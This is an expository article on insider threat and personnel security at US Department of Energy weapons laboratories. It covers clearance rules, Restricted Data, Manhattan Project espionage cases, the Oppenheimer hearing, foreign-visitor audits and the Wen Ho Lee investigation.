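# Insider Threat and Personnel Security at Department of Energy Laboratories

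## The laboratories, their secrets and the people cleared to see them

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and it decides who may see the secrets inside them. Personnel security is the work of judging whether a physicist, a machinist or a computer administrator is loyal and reliable enough to have access, and whether that is still true years later. Insider threat is the broader problem of people who have access and do harm with it, on purpose or by accident. Fences and guards are of limited use against insiders because they are allowed to enter.

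### Weapons laboratories and open-science laboratories

DOE has 17 national laboratories, and three of them design and maintain nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, in northern New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and still designs the nuclear explosive in a warhead. Lawrence Livermore, east of San Francisco, does the same work. The government set it up in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. Sandia, which has its main site in Albuquerque and a smaller one next to Livermore, engineers most of the rest of the weapon, including the electronics that arm and fire it and the mechanisms that prevent accidental or unauthorized detonation.

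The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. After that, the three laboratories relied heavily on computer simulation, checked against the records of past tests, to judge whether ageing weapons would still work. Much of what they protect is therefore code and data, which a person can copy while leaving the originals in place.

The three weapons laboratories are among eight sites under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE since 2000. *Nuclear Security* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, lists all eight. The other five are mostly production sites, such as the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle the weapons, and the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which handles enriched uranium.

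Open-science laboratories differ from weapons laboratories in the purpose of their main machines. Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne outside Chicago have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, along with X-ray and neutron sources, and outside scientists compete for time on them. Many of those scientists are foreign, most publish what they find, and ordinary users need no security clearance. The two kinds of laboratory overlap, because the weapons laboratories also publish plenty of unclassified research and Oak Ridge does some classified work.

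### Who owns, who employs, who decides

Nearly everyone at these laboratories works for a contractor rather than the government. DOE owns the land, buildings and equipment, and hires a university, a company or a partnership of the two to run each laboratory under a management and operating contract. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006, and a subsidiary of Honeywell took over Sandia in 2017. The contractor hires, pays and supervises the scientists, and can fire them.

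GAO counted over 13,000 federal employees and more than 120,000 contractor employees at DOE in 2022, so contractors employed about nine in ten of the department's workers. As of January 2023, contractors ran 23 DOE sites.

The Department of Energy, not its contractors, decides who gets a clearance. Its order on clearances, *Personnel Security* (2022), reserves "absolute authority" over personnel security decisions to the department and requires officials to process contractor employees in the same way as federal ones. A laboratory can therefore offer a physicist a job that she cannot do because the department denies her a clearance, and the laboratory director cannot overrule that decision.

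The contractor handles day-to-day protection of the secrets. It runs the security program, trains the staff and writes the site's security plan, which a federal official reviews and approves. DOE restated this division in August 2026, when it replaced eight older security directives with a single order, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026). Under that order, accepting a security risk is a federal responsibility that officials may not delegate. A contractor can calculate that a vault is vulnerable and recommend accepting the risk, but a federal employee must agree.

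DOE writes its security requirements into the contract and can impose civil penalties on a contractor that breaks the rules on classified information. Once a federal official approves a site's security plan, the plan has the force of a DOE order, and breaching it can bring the same penalties. The 2026 order also moves away from uniform, prescriptive rules towards plans that each site tailors to its own risks. DOE presents this as a way to cut cost and delay, but the order is too new for anyone to know whether it also weakens security. The separate orders on clearances and insider threat remain in force.

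### Restricted Data

Officials classify most American secrets under a presidential order, and the material is called National Security Information. The current order, *EO 13526* (2010) in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets three levels according to how much damage disclosure could do to national security. Top Secret is for information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage," Secret is for serious damage, and Confidential is for lesser damage.

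Nuclear weapons secrets have a separate legal basis. Congress created the category of Restricted Data by statute, in the Atomic Energy Act, and as the Federal Register (2018) records, the Act gives DOE authority over it across the whole government. The detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Restricted Data means all data on:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
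- the production of special nuclear material, which is plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The definition excludes information the government has since declassified or moved out of the category. Restricted Data uses the same three levels, Top Secret, Secret and Confidential, so a document can be "Secret" under either system. This causes a fair amount of confusion, and the two kinds of Secret follow different rules.

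National Security Information becomes classified when an official decides that it should be, whereas DOE treats new information that falls under the definition of Restricted Data as classified until the director of its Office of Classification rules on it. People often call this "born secret". For example, if a Livermore designer works out a new way to shape a weapon component, the idea is presumed classified before any official has heard of it.

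That presumption has limits. The director must ask, among other things, whether knowledgeable outsiders already know the information, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. The director cannot classify the information if significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy. Officials also may not use the category to hide a violation of the law or spare an agency embarrassment.

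Restricted Data also stays classified longer. Much National Security Information comes up for automatic declassification after a set date or event. The Code of Federal Regulations prohibits that for Restricted Data, so a weapon design from the 1950s stays secret until DOE declassifies it, even if the military retired the weapon decades ago. A leak does not end the secrecy either. If a cleared scientist sees what looks like a real design detail in a magazine, she may not confirm or correct it, because a comment from someone in her position could do more damage than the article.

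The category is also unusually broad. The Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can declare in writing that information is Restricted Data even if a private person produced it without a government contract or government money. They cannot delegate that decision, and DOE must announce each one in the Federal Register without giving the details.

A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified despite its name. It mainly covers information about the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where they are deployed. DOE and the Defense Department have jointly moved this information out of the Restricted Data category so that the armed forces can handle it more like their other secrets.

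DOE presumes that basic research in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and engineering is unclassified, along with most information about civilian power reactors. For plutonium, the presumption depends on the conditions under study. Its physical and chemical properties at ordinary temperature and pressure are presumed unclassified. Its behaviour under the conditions inside a nuclear explosion, where the data are useful mainly to weapon designers, is presumed to be Restricted Data, which scientists need a clearance to see.

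### Q and L clearances

DOE grants two clearances, which it calls access authorizations. The higher, the Q, requires the same background investigation as a Top Secret clearance elsewhere in government, but a Top Secret clearance does not by itself include a Q. Q holders are eligible for access to Restricted Data at every level and to the most sensitive quantities of nuclear material. The L requires an investigation like the one for a Secret clearance and covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, plus smaller or less sensitive quantities of nuclear material. DOE tells job applicants in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that Secret Restricted Data requires a Q because the department regards Restricted Data as more sensitive than other classified information. An L holder can therefore qualify to read an ordinary Secret report but not a Secret weapon drawing.

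A security clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets but does not entitle them to see any particular one. Before seeing a secret, they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, meaning that their job requires that specific information. The Department of Energy's personnel order prohibits access based solely on a clearance, an office or a job title. Members of Congress and Supreme Court justices are eligible without a background investigation, but they must also have a need-to-know.

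Under the personnel order, managers also may not request clearances to build up a pool of cleared workers, to prepare for classified work that nobody has yet specified, or to avoid escorting people around a secure building. Such clearances would add to the number of people who could do damage.

Only US citizens aged 18 or over can hold a clearance. In rare cases DOE gives a foreigner a limited authorization, if the person has an unusual skill that a mission urgently needs and no qualified citizen is available. Even then, the foreigner may see only information that the US government could release to his or her own country.

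### Insiders and the harm they do

The Department of Energy's *Insider Threat Program* (2024) defines an insider as any person with authorized access to a government or contractor resource, which can mean people, buildings, information, equipment, networks or systems. An insider need not hold a clearance, be American or be on the payroll. A guest researcher with an account on an Argonne supercomputer counts, as does a cleaner who holds a badge. GAO's count of roughly 130,000 employees is therefore a minimum for the number of insiders.

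The same order defines an insider threat as the threat that such a person will use that access "wittingly or unwittingly" to harm the security of the United States, so the term includes an honest employee who makes a mistake.

An insider commits espionage by passing secrets to a foreign government, whether for money, out of conviction or under pressure. A leaker also discloses secrets without permission, but to a journalist or the public, and often believes that the public ought to know. Theft can involve documents, equipment or, most seriously, nuclear material. Sabotage means damaging a weapon, a computer system or a facility from the inside. DOE also counts workplace violence as an insider threat, and its definition extends to people who may harm themselves.

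Careless mistakes are far more common than any of these. According to GAO, DOE counted about 250 insider-related security incidents in 2017 and considered about 100 of them serious. Most were unintentional. People sent classified information over unclassified systems, left security areas unattended or failed to protect classified material properly. Only a handful appeared malicious. The example GAO describes was a bribery case unrelated to espionage, in which an official took nearly $500,000 in exchange for favours and received an 18-month prison sentence.

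The 2017 tally was still the most recent one when GAO published its audit in 2023. It covers only unclassified incidents and omits spies who have not been caught, so it gives little indication of how much espionage there is, though it is good evidence that carelessness makes up most of what security staff see. The total also does not measure damage, since one successful spy could do more harm than all 250 incidents.

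It is also hard to tell the kinds of incident apart at the start. When a classified disk is missing from a safe, a spy may have taken it, a colleague may have borrowed it or someone may have filed it in the wrong drawer. The Department of Energy's 2026 security order divides incidents by outcome into violations, where officials know or suspect that a secret or an asset was lost or compromised, and infractions, where someone broke a procedure without that result. Neither category identifies the motive, which investigators have to establish.

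### Four separate tasks

DOE does four things about insiders, and people often run them together, especially after a scandal, when everything becomes "security".

**Vetting** means judging whether a person is trustworthy enough to be given access and to keep it. Federal personnel security offices decide this based on a background investigation and, increasingly, automated record checks that continue for as long as the clearance lasts. People who handle nuclear explosives or certain weapons material also go through the Human Reliability Program, which looks for medical, psychological and drug or alcohol problems that might impair their judgment.

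The laboratories limit what each person may see or touch on the assumption that some vetted people will prove untrustworthy or make mistakes. These limits include need-to-know and the Sigma categories, which divide weapon data into compartments that require separate approval. For nuclear explosives and other sensitive items, DOE uses two-person control, which requires authorized people to have an unobstructed view of each other or of the item. The people who run the work set most of these limits, because a federal clearance officer cannot know which files a particular designer needs on a given day.

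The ban on granting clearances to avoid escorts makes sense. If a manager gets everyone in a building a Q clearance so that nobody has to lock a door, the building relies on vetting instead of limits on access, and a single bad judgment about one person exposes all of it.

**Watching** covers what people do with the access they have. Physical measures include sensors and inspections. On computers, it takes the form of user activity monitoring, which the Department of Energy's insider threat order defines as the technical ability to observe and record an individual's actions on any device that accesses government information. Watching can catch mistakes that vetting almost never will, such as an honest employee attaching the wrong file to an email.

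When a suspicion arises at a DOE site, a local working group with members from security, personnel, cybersecurity and counterintelligence gathers the facts. The counterintelligence officers review the case first to decide whether a foreign power may be involved. If so, the case can go to the Federal Bureau of Investigation.

The four tasks have different standards of proof, and mixing the tasks does the most harm when it confuses those standards. DOE can withhold a clearance because of unresolved doubt about a person, such as heavy debts or undisclosed foreign contacts, without claiming that the person broke the law. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Someone can therefore properly lose a clearance on evidence that would never support a charge of spying, so the loss is not evidence that the person was a spy.

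## Spies and secrecy rules from the Manhattan Project to the mid-1990s

During the Second World War the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, later called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", meaning that each worker should know everything the job required and nothing more. Civilian officials had already divided uranium research into compartments before the Army took over in 1942. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, Groves extended the practice to almost everything. For example, factory managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that nobody could work out what the plant was making.

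### The argument over compartments

Groves worried about German, Japanese and Soviet spies. He also thought compartments sped up the work by keeping scientists off each other's problems. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist he chose to direct Los Alamos, accepted tight controls between the laboratory and the outside world but wanted cleared scientists to talk freely inside the laboratory. He doubted that people who saw only fragments of the problem could design a bomb.

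Groves at first planned to put the scientists in uniform. Two physicists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, objected that research would suffer under military command. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program, Groves then promised in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943, and the Army never militarized it. Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist who was helping run the laboratory, still resigned in April 1943 after about a month. He told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant working "with three hands tied behind your back", a remark that *Here's your damned organization chart* also quotes.

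Groves and Oppenheimer settled on openness within Los Alamos and restrictions outside it. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer's rules of June 1943 allowed written material to go to anyone it would help to work more effectively or protect secrets more easily. Nobody regulated conversation, though managers urged people to think before speaking. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained that speakers discussed too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that the meetings raised morale. They compromised by admitting scientific staff and excluding technicians.

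Groves controlled the exchange of information between sites much more tightly. In June 1943 he agreed on rules with Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory that worked on plutonium production. The two laboratories could exchange only data that helped both of them, and only through people named in the agreement. Groves also banned discussion at Los Alamos of other sites' production schedules, even though the bomb designers needed to know when material would arrive.

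Leo Szilard, a physicist at Chicago, told Congress after the war that compartmentalizing information had delayed the bomb by 18 months. He said nobody had put together the separate facts showing that factories could make enough uranium-235. His estimate can't be tested, and he was one of the policy's fiercest critics. James Franck, another Chicago physicist, conceded in 1945 that the Army had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but he called the wasted talent and time a "stiff price."

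### Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass

At least three people at Los Alamos gave bomb secrets to the Soviet Union during the war. The most damaging was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain in 1933 and later became a British citizen. According to *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, he held a British clearance for atomic work from 1941 and joined the Manhattan Project with a British team in 1943.

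Groves accepted Britain's assurance that every member of its team had passed security checks, and the Americans did not vet Fuchs themselves. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had reports that Fuchs was a communist, but one of its officers argued that he would be less of a security risk in America because he would struggle to meet communists there. British officials chose to tell the Americans little about his past.

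Fuchs had volunteered to Soviet intelligence in 1942 and stayed in contact until 1949, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*. He passed on details of the plutonium bomb's design, including implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives until it detonates. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* describes another check after the war, which covered the old allegations of communist activity and found nothing incriminating. Venona, an American and British project to decode wartime Soviet messages, exposed him in 1949. Fuchs confessed, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison in 1950.

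Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, so a background check had little adult life to examine. He approached Soviet contacts himself while on leave in New York in 1944, and gave them implosion data that confirmed and added to what Fuchs supplied. Neither man knew about the other. Venona decrypts also exposed Hall, and the FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing. Prosecutors never charged him because the decoded messages were the main evidence, and using them in court would have revealed the codebreaking.

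David Greenglass was an Army sergeant who worked as a machinist on parts for the implosion experiments. The Army sent him to Los Alamos even though he had belonged to the Young Communist League. He passed sketches of moulds for the shaped explosives, along with a rough description of the bomb, to a spy ring run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. The FBI traced him in 1950 through Harry Gold, who had also been Fuchs's courier. Greenglass pleaded guilty and testified against Rosenberg and his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and the government executed both of them in 1953.

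Tighter compartments would probably not have stopped Fuchs, who worked on the implosion calculations themselves. Even the strictest version of Groves's rule would have given him access to the most valuable part of what he betrayed. The case for compartments is stronger for Hall, a junior experimenter who could attend the colloquium and learn about parts of the weapon he did not work on. Greenglass, a technician, was already shut out of those meetings, and what he passed on was much cruder, though his lack of scientific training also helps explain that.

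Compartments did not keep spies out of the other laboratories either. Employees at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet consulate by early 1943, and a Soviet agent had obtained considerable technical material from Chicago by April 1944. Investigators identified the suspects at both laboratories, which dismissed them. At Los Alamos, the project's counterintelligence officers learned of the spying only after the war. Better vetting might have caught Fuchs, and perhaps Greenglass, but Hall would have been hard to catch without surveillance.

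### Congress writes the clearance rules

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned wartime practice into law. It transferred the weapons program from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. DOE later inherited the program. Before a contractor could give an employee Restricted Data, the FBI had to investigate the person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the Commission then had to determine that access would not endanger the common defense or security.

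Groves had written that speed was "paramount" and that security decisions had to serve completion of the bomb, so he could accept a doubtful person whose skills he needed. The new test concerned danger and did not mention usefulness. Congress let people from the Manhattan Project keep their access while the FBI investigated them. Groves warned the Commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, that some of the workers he was taking over had derogatory information in their files.

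The new system also had a gap in its handling of allies. In October 1947 a British official wrote to the Commission requesting a clearance for Fuchs, who was about to visit. The Commission granted it by letter 16 days later, while Fuchs was still spying.

Congress moved most routine investigations from the FBI to the Civil Service Commission in 1952, leaving the FBI with the most sensitive cases. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and allowed more sharing with allies, which meant that many more people needed some access to restricted data. The Act kept the requirement that a person's access not endanger national security, but it required the Atomic Energy Commission to match the depth of each investigation to the importance of the data. The Q and L clearances still follow that principle.

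### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer gave money to communist-backed causes in the 1930s, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communist Party members. In June 1943 Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, concluded that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Pash suggested warning him about the espionage laws and assigning him bodyguards who would also keep watch on him. Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later told the Secretary of War that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer.

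That August Oppenheimer told Pash that an intermediary had sought information for the Soviets from Berkeley scientists, but refused to name the man. When Groves later ordered him to, he named Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French literature at Berkeley. The National Counterintelligence Center considers it unlikely that Chevalier passed on any secrets.

The Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. Its charges covered his old associations, the Chevalier affair and his opposition to a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. All three members found him loyal, but two voted against restoring his clearance. A day before the clearance was due to expire, the Commission upheld that result by four votes to one, citing "fundamental defects" in his character.

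The government had known most of the facts about Oppenheimer's associations since 1943, but the clearance standard had changed, and so had how much the government needed him. Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the Commission's reading of the 1946 Act. He later wrote, in a passage the Nuclear Museum quotes, that he had never considered the wartime clearance a mistake.

Oppenheimer admitted at the hearing that he had lied to security officers about a Soviet approach, which was a serious argument against him regardless of his friends' politics. An official could reasonably withhold secrets from a loyal person who did that. But the charge about the hydrogen bomb treated policy advice as a sign of unreliability, which gave other advisers a reason to keep quiet. The procedure was also unfair. The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers, and his lead lawyer lacked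 the clearance to see some of the evidence. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules, but she did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance.

### Tiger Trap and Peter Lee

Two later cases involving China show how hard it was to prosecute suspected leaks of weapons secrets. In one, which the FBI called Tiger Trap, investigators suspected a Taiwan-born scientist at Livermore of helping China obtain data on the W70, a neutron warhead, which is designed to cause a larger share of its deaths by radiation than an ordinary nuclear weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service report *China*, last updated in 2006, China allegedly used the data for a test in 1988 and also passed it to Pakistan.

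The scientist lost his job after a two-year investigation, but there was not enough evidence to charge him. The report's dates are inconsistent. It puts the start of the investigation at perhaps 1986, but it also describes a 1982 phone call to the suspect from Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom the FBI investigated from 1982 to 1984 because of the call. The chronology in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999) lists an unnamed case whose dates fit better. The FBI opened that case in the late 1970s, and it ended without a prosecution because neither the suspect nor the foreign agent confessed.

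Peter Lee, a physicist not related to Wen Ho Lee, had worked at Los Alamos on using lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions. In a plea bargain in December 1997, he admitted describing that classified work to Chinese nuclear scientists on a trip in 1985. He also admitted failing to disclose lectures he gave in China in 1997 about using radar to track submarines. His lawyer said that Lee was not a spy and had wanted to help Chinese colleagues and improve his own reputation.

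After a seven-year FBI investigation, a judge sentenced Lee in March 1998 to a year in a halfway house. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, partly because the Navy did not want to discuss the radar work in open court and partly because DOE had declassified the laser information in 1993, eight years after he disclosed it. The disclosure was still illegal, but declassification would have made it much harder to persuade a jury that the disclosure had done grave harm.

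### Openness and the audit warnings

Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary wanted her department to be more open about its past, and in December 1993 she disclosed 204 nuclear tests that the government had kept secret. The Cold War was over, and historians and people living near the test sites had good reason to want the records. The weapons laboratories were also taking on more unclassified research, much of it with foreign partners.

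The weapons laboratories received an average of nearly 6,000 foreign visitors a year between January 1993 and June 1996, 55 percent more than in 1986 and 1987, according to *DOE Security*, a 1996 GAO statement. DOE had meanwhile given the laboratories more authority to approve visits to nonsensitive areas.

Auditors had warned about these visits before the increase. In 1988 GAO reviewed 181 visitors from communist countries and found that DOE had not obtained background checks on 119 of the 176 who required them. DOE had also identified only one of 818 visits as involving a sensitive subject, but GAO found at least 37 more.

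In 1994 DOE exempted Los Alamos and Sandia from most background checks on foreign visitors because processing delays were forcing some visits to be canceled. GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997) compared the results with those at Livermore, which had not sought an exemption. The comparison covers visitors from 1994 to 1996 from countries that DOE considered sensitive, such as Russia and China.

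| Laboratory | Share of visits checked | Checks obtained | Visits from sensitive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 44% | 700 | 1,602 |
| Los Alamos | 5% | 139 | 2,714 |
| Sandia | 5% | 53 | 1,156 |

GAO documented 13 cases in which people with suspected links to foreign intelligence entered Los Alamos or Sandia without a background check. It could not confirm that any of them had compromised a secret. DOE's reply that GAO overstated the value of the checks had some merit, because officials rarely refused a visit even when a check produced derogatory information. But a warning let them add an escort or keep the visitor out of particular buildings. About 4 percent of the checks DOE obtained produced such information, so several thousand unchecked visits probably included a fair number that officials would have handled differently.

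DOE had few counterintelligence staff who might have noticed trouble after a visitor arrived. In 1992 the intelligence agencies reviewed DOE's program and found that it was underfunded and had too few people to debrief employees. In March 1994 the FBI recalled the agents it had lent to DOE, complaining that DOE headquarters had so little control that trying to manage the problem of foreign visitors was futile. The laboratories paid for their own counterintelligence out of overhead, and DOE could not require them to act on its recommendations.

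DOE also had problems screening its own workforce. GAO reported in 1987 that DOE was late in reinvestigating people who held clearances, and the department did not eliminate that backlog until 1993. In its January 1996 security report, DOE still found people who held clearances merely for convenience.

Spending on counterintelligence bore little relation to the number of visitors. In 1996 Livermore had the equivalent of 5.5 full-time counterintelligence staff and about 550 visitors from sensitive countries, while Los Alamos had the equivalent of 1.1 and nearly 1,000 such visitors. When DOE headquarters reviewed the Los Alamos program that year, it found one counterintelligence officer.

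## The Wen Ho Lee investigation, 1994–2000

In 1996, the FBI opened a full espionage investigation of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, where DOE reviewers found one counterintelligence officer that year. Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen, had joined the laboratory in 1978 and had been in X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons, since 1982. His work involved codes, the computer programs that simulate what happens inside a weapon as it explodes. Investigators suspected him of giving China the design of an American warhead but never showed that he had. Meanwhile, they missed that he was copying weapons codes to an open computer network and then to tape.

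Two official reviews reconstructed the case. Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, led the Attorney General's Review Team, a Justice Department group that finished its work in May 2000. Its main findings are in *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*. A Senate subcommittee chaired by Arlen Specter then produced the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). The government deleted many names and some whole passages from the Bellows text before releasing it, so several people in this account are anonymous.

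### Why the FBI already knew about Lee

In December 1982 an FBI wiretap on the Livermore scientist in the Tiger Trap case picked up a call from Lee, who offered to find out who had "squealed" on him. Lee denied the contact when agents first questioned him. He later explained that he had been sending papers to Taiwanese nuclear researchers and thought the other man was in trouble for doing the same. Lee's papers were unclassified but subject to export controls. The FBI sent him to meet the Livermore suspect, gave him a polygraph in January 1984, considered his answers satisfactory and closed the case that March.

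DOE's security office had recommended in 1982 that Lee lose his access to sensitive work. The Attorney General's Review Team thought the FBI ran its first investigation of Lee well, but criticized the bureau for never formally giving DOE the damaging information it had collected, which might have led the department to revoke his clearance.

In 1994 a senior Chinese nuclear weapons scientist visited Los Alamos and greeted Lee warmly. Lee had never reported knowing him, although DOE's rules required it. The FBI also heard an allegation that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with codes and software, and it opened a preliminary inquiry but didn't examine his computer. In November 1995 it set the inquiry aside because DOE was investigating what seemed to be a bigger case.

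### The W88 and the narrowing to one suspect

The W88, the warhead on the Navy's Trident II missile, was the most modern in the American arsenal in the 1990s. In 1995 a Chinese national handed US officials a large cache of documents. A 74-page document in the cache, dated 1988, included a two-page chart of facts about American warheads, some of them classified details of the W88. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had directed the man who delivered it, but analysts who studied the document still judged that it contained real American secrets.

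US officials also knew that China had recently made rapid progress in weapon design. Many of them inferred from the two facts that China had advanced because it had stolen the W88 design, but China could have held a few stolen details and still done most of the work itself. A panel of weapons experts that DOE convened to study the question established only a limited compromise of classified data.

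In September 1995 DOE announced an "administrative inquiry" into the loss of W88 design information and assigned one investigator to it, with help from an FBI agent on loan. Bellows's team examined the inquiry in a separate chapter, *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, and found that DOE had misstated the predicate, meaning the facts that justify opening an investigation. DOE had described a much broader loss to the FBI than the evidence supported. The extent of the loss affected who could be a suspect, because the whole design could have come from a small group of people with deep access, while a handful of facts could have come from anyone at a long list of sites.

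The investigators started with people who had access to W88 data and had traveled to China. At Los Alamos they found 70 employees who had traveled there, then narrowed the list to those who also had access. They never examined Pantex, Sandia or DOE headquarters, although W88 information had probably reached all three. DOE excluded everyone at Livermore because a scientist there misunderstood a question, apparently about when the laboratory had received the data.

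The FBI agent on loan to DOE expected a much wider investigation to follow. In March 1996 he wrote a plan that listed the other sites to check and recommended formal interviews with the experts. DOE's intelligence office deleted the plan from the final report, along with a warning that the team still had to review records elsewhere. The office also dropped another suspect without new evidence, and Bellows's team thought this made the case against Lee look stronger than it was. The agent's name appeared on the report's cover, but he never saw the final version.

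DOE delivered the report on 28 May 1996. It described Lee as the only person the inquiry had identified with opportunity, motive and legitimate access. Bellows's team considered this close to meaningless, since other people had both worked on the W88 and visited China. The proposed motive, that Lee wanted to raise his standing with senior Chinese officials, could apply to almost any traitor.

Two days later the FBI opened a full investigation of Lee and his wife Sylvia, a former Los Alamos employee who had often hosted Chinese visitors. It opened no investigation of anyone else. Agents conducted three interviews about the technical evidence that September but did not ask for the panel's written conclusions. A CIA assessment in September 1997 gave the FBI another chance to notice the mistake, but it again failed to do so.

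### The surveillance request and Lee's access

The FBI wanted to monitor Lee under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets a secret court approve surveillance when there is probable cause to believe that someone is an agent of a foreign power. The Justice Department vets these applications before they reach the court. On 12 August 1997 its lawyers refused to forward this one. They said the FBI had not shown that the Lees were the ones who gave China the W88 data and had little evidence that the Lees were currently spying.

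After Justice Department lawyers refused to apply for a court order to monitor Lee under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an FBI official appealed to Attorney General Janet Reno. She passed the matter to an aide who had never worked on such an application. He agreed with the refusal, and nobody told Reno. The Senate Judiciary Committee argued that the lawyers had confused probable cause with proof of guilt. Justice officials could not remember the surveillance court ever rejecting an application, though it received about 800 a year.

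Bellows also concluded that the surveillance application established probable cause, so the lawyers were wrong to refuse it on the facts they had. But his team added that the application repeated DOE's misstatements, so nobody who knew the truth could properly have submitted it to a court.

Lee kept his access to weapons secrets during this time. In July 1996 the FBI asked Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker to leave him in place so that he wouldn't realize he was under suspicion, and Hecker agreed. Charles Curtis, the deputy energy secretary, was uneasy about this but wrongly assumed that the FBI was tapping Lee's phone.

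On the day the lawyers refused the application, FBI Director Louis Freeh told Curtis's successor, Elizabeth Moler, that DOE should no longer leave Lee in place for the investigation's sake and should "take that right off the table". According to *Wen Ho Lee's Continuing Access to Nuclear Weapons Secrets*, another chapter of the Bellows review, Moler thought Freeh was "freelancing" and that the FBI still wanted Lee kept unaware. DOE took no action for the next 16 months.

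Officials reassured each other that Lee was only working on old codes. Bellows's team pointed out that they should have asked what he had access to, which included X Division's classified computers and a vault holding 50,000 classified documents. Los Alamos proposed a palm reader for the vault, which its counterintelligence staff saw as a way to exclude Lee without alerting him. DOE twice refused to approve it because nobody had told the officials handling the request why it mattered. In October 1997, an FBI section chief still mistakenly believed the new controls were in place.

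### How the codes got onto tape

Los Alamos kept its files in a shared storage system with a classified side and an open side. In 1993 and 1994 Lee packed weapons files from the classified side into 19 archives, then moved the archives to a directory on the open side.

Lee's last step was to copy 17 of the 19 archives onto nine portable tape cartridges. He had no tape drive, so he used one on the workstation of a colleague in T Division, which did unclassified work. In 1997 he made a tenth tape, which investigators called Tape N, directly from the classified system. By then the laboratory's computer managers had installed a tape drive on his classified machine, even though he was the main suspect in an espionage investigation.

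The files came to more than 800 megabytes, or over 400,000 pages. They included input decks, which describe the materials and geometry of a particular device, and the source code of the simulation programs. Tape N held the current code for designing a weapon's primary, the fission bomb that sets off the thermonuclear stage. Lee made the tape in April 1997, the same month that FBI, DOE and laboratory officials met several times to discuss which project he should work on next.

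The open side was connected to the internet. The Senate Judiciary Committee considered it vulnerable even to unsophisticated hackers, but nobody has shown that an outsider copied the files.

When Lee copied the files, Los Alamos had designated them PARD, short for "protect as restricted data". The designation covers large volumes of computer output that may contain secrets but nobody has reviewed line by line, and its handling rules were looser than those for documents marked Secret. Reviewers classified the files as Secret or Confidential Restricted Data, the labels prosecutors later used, only after Lee lost his job. His defenders saw this as the government making the case more serious after the fact.

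Their point has some merit, but weapon design information is "born secret" whether or not it is labeled, and Lee had worked on these codes for years. The PARD designation is more relevant to what he thought he was doing, and therefore to whether he intended harm.

The laboratory's Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Recording system built profiles of each user's normal activity and flagged departures from them. It flagged Lee's transfers in 1993, but it also flagged about 180 users in an average week, and DOE later said that many scientists were moving data at the time because of a change in the computer system. Staff didn't investigate the alert or tell counterintelligence. The records for 1994 later turned out to be missing. The system flagged Lee again in 1997, while the FBI was investigating him, but the FBI didn't learn of this until April 1999.

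In November 1996 the FBI asked the laboratory's counterintelligence officer for access to Lee's computer. Lee had signed a form in 1995 consenting to monitoring, but the officer didn't know about it, and FBI lawyers concluded that agents needed a court order. According to the Attorney General's Review Team, agents could have searched the files without one at any time from 1996 to 1998, and perhaps as early as 1994.

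A search in 1994 could have stopped Lee before he finished copying files to tape. The surveillance refused in August 1997 would have begun four months after he made Tape N, the last tape known to investigators, but it might still have led the FBI to the tapes.

### The polygraph and the missing tapes

By late 1998 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox was examining Chinese acquisition of American technology, and DOE expected criticism. The department's new counterintelligence chief, Edward Curran, decided to have Lee questioned and polygraphed when he returned from a trip to Taiwan. Examiners from Wackenhut, a security contractor, tested him on 23 December and reported that he had passed. DOE suspended his access to X Division anyway and moved him to T Division the next day.

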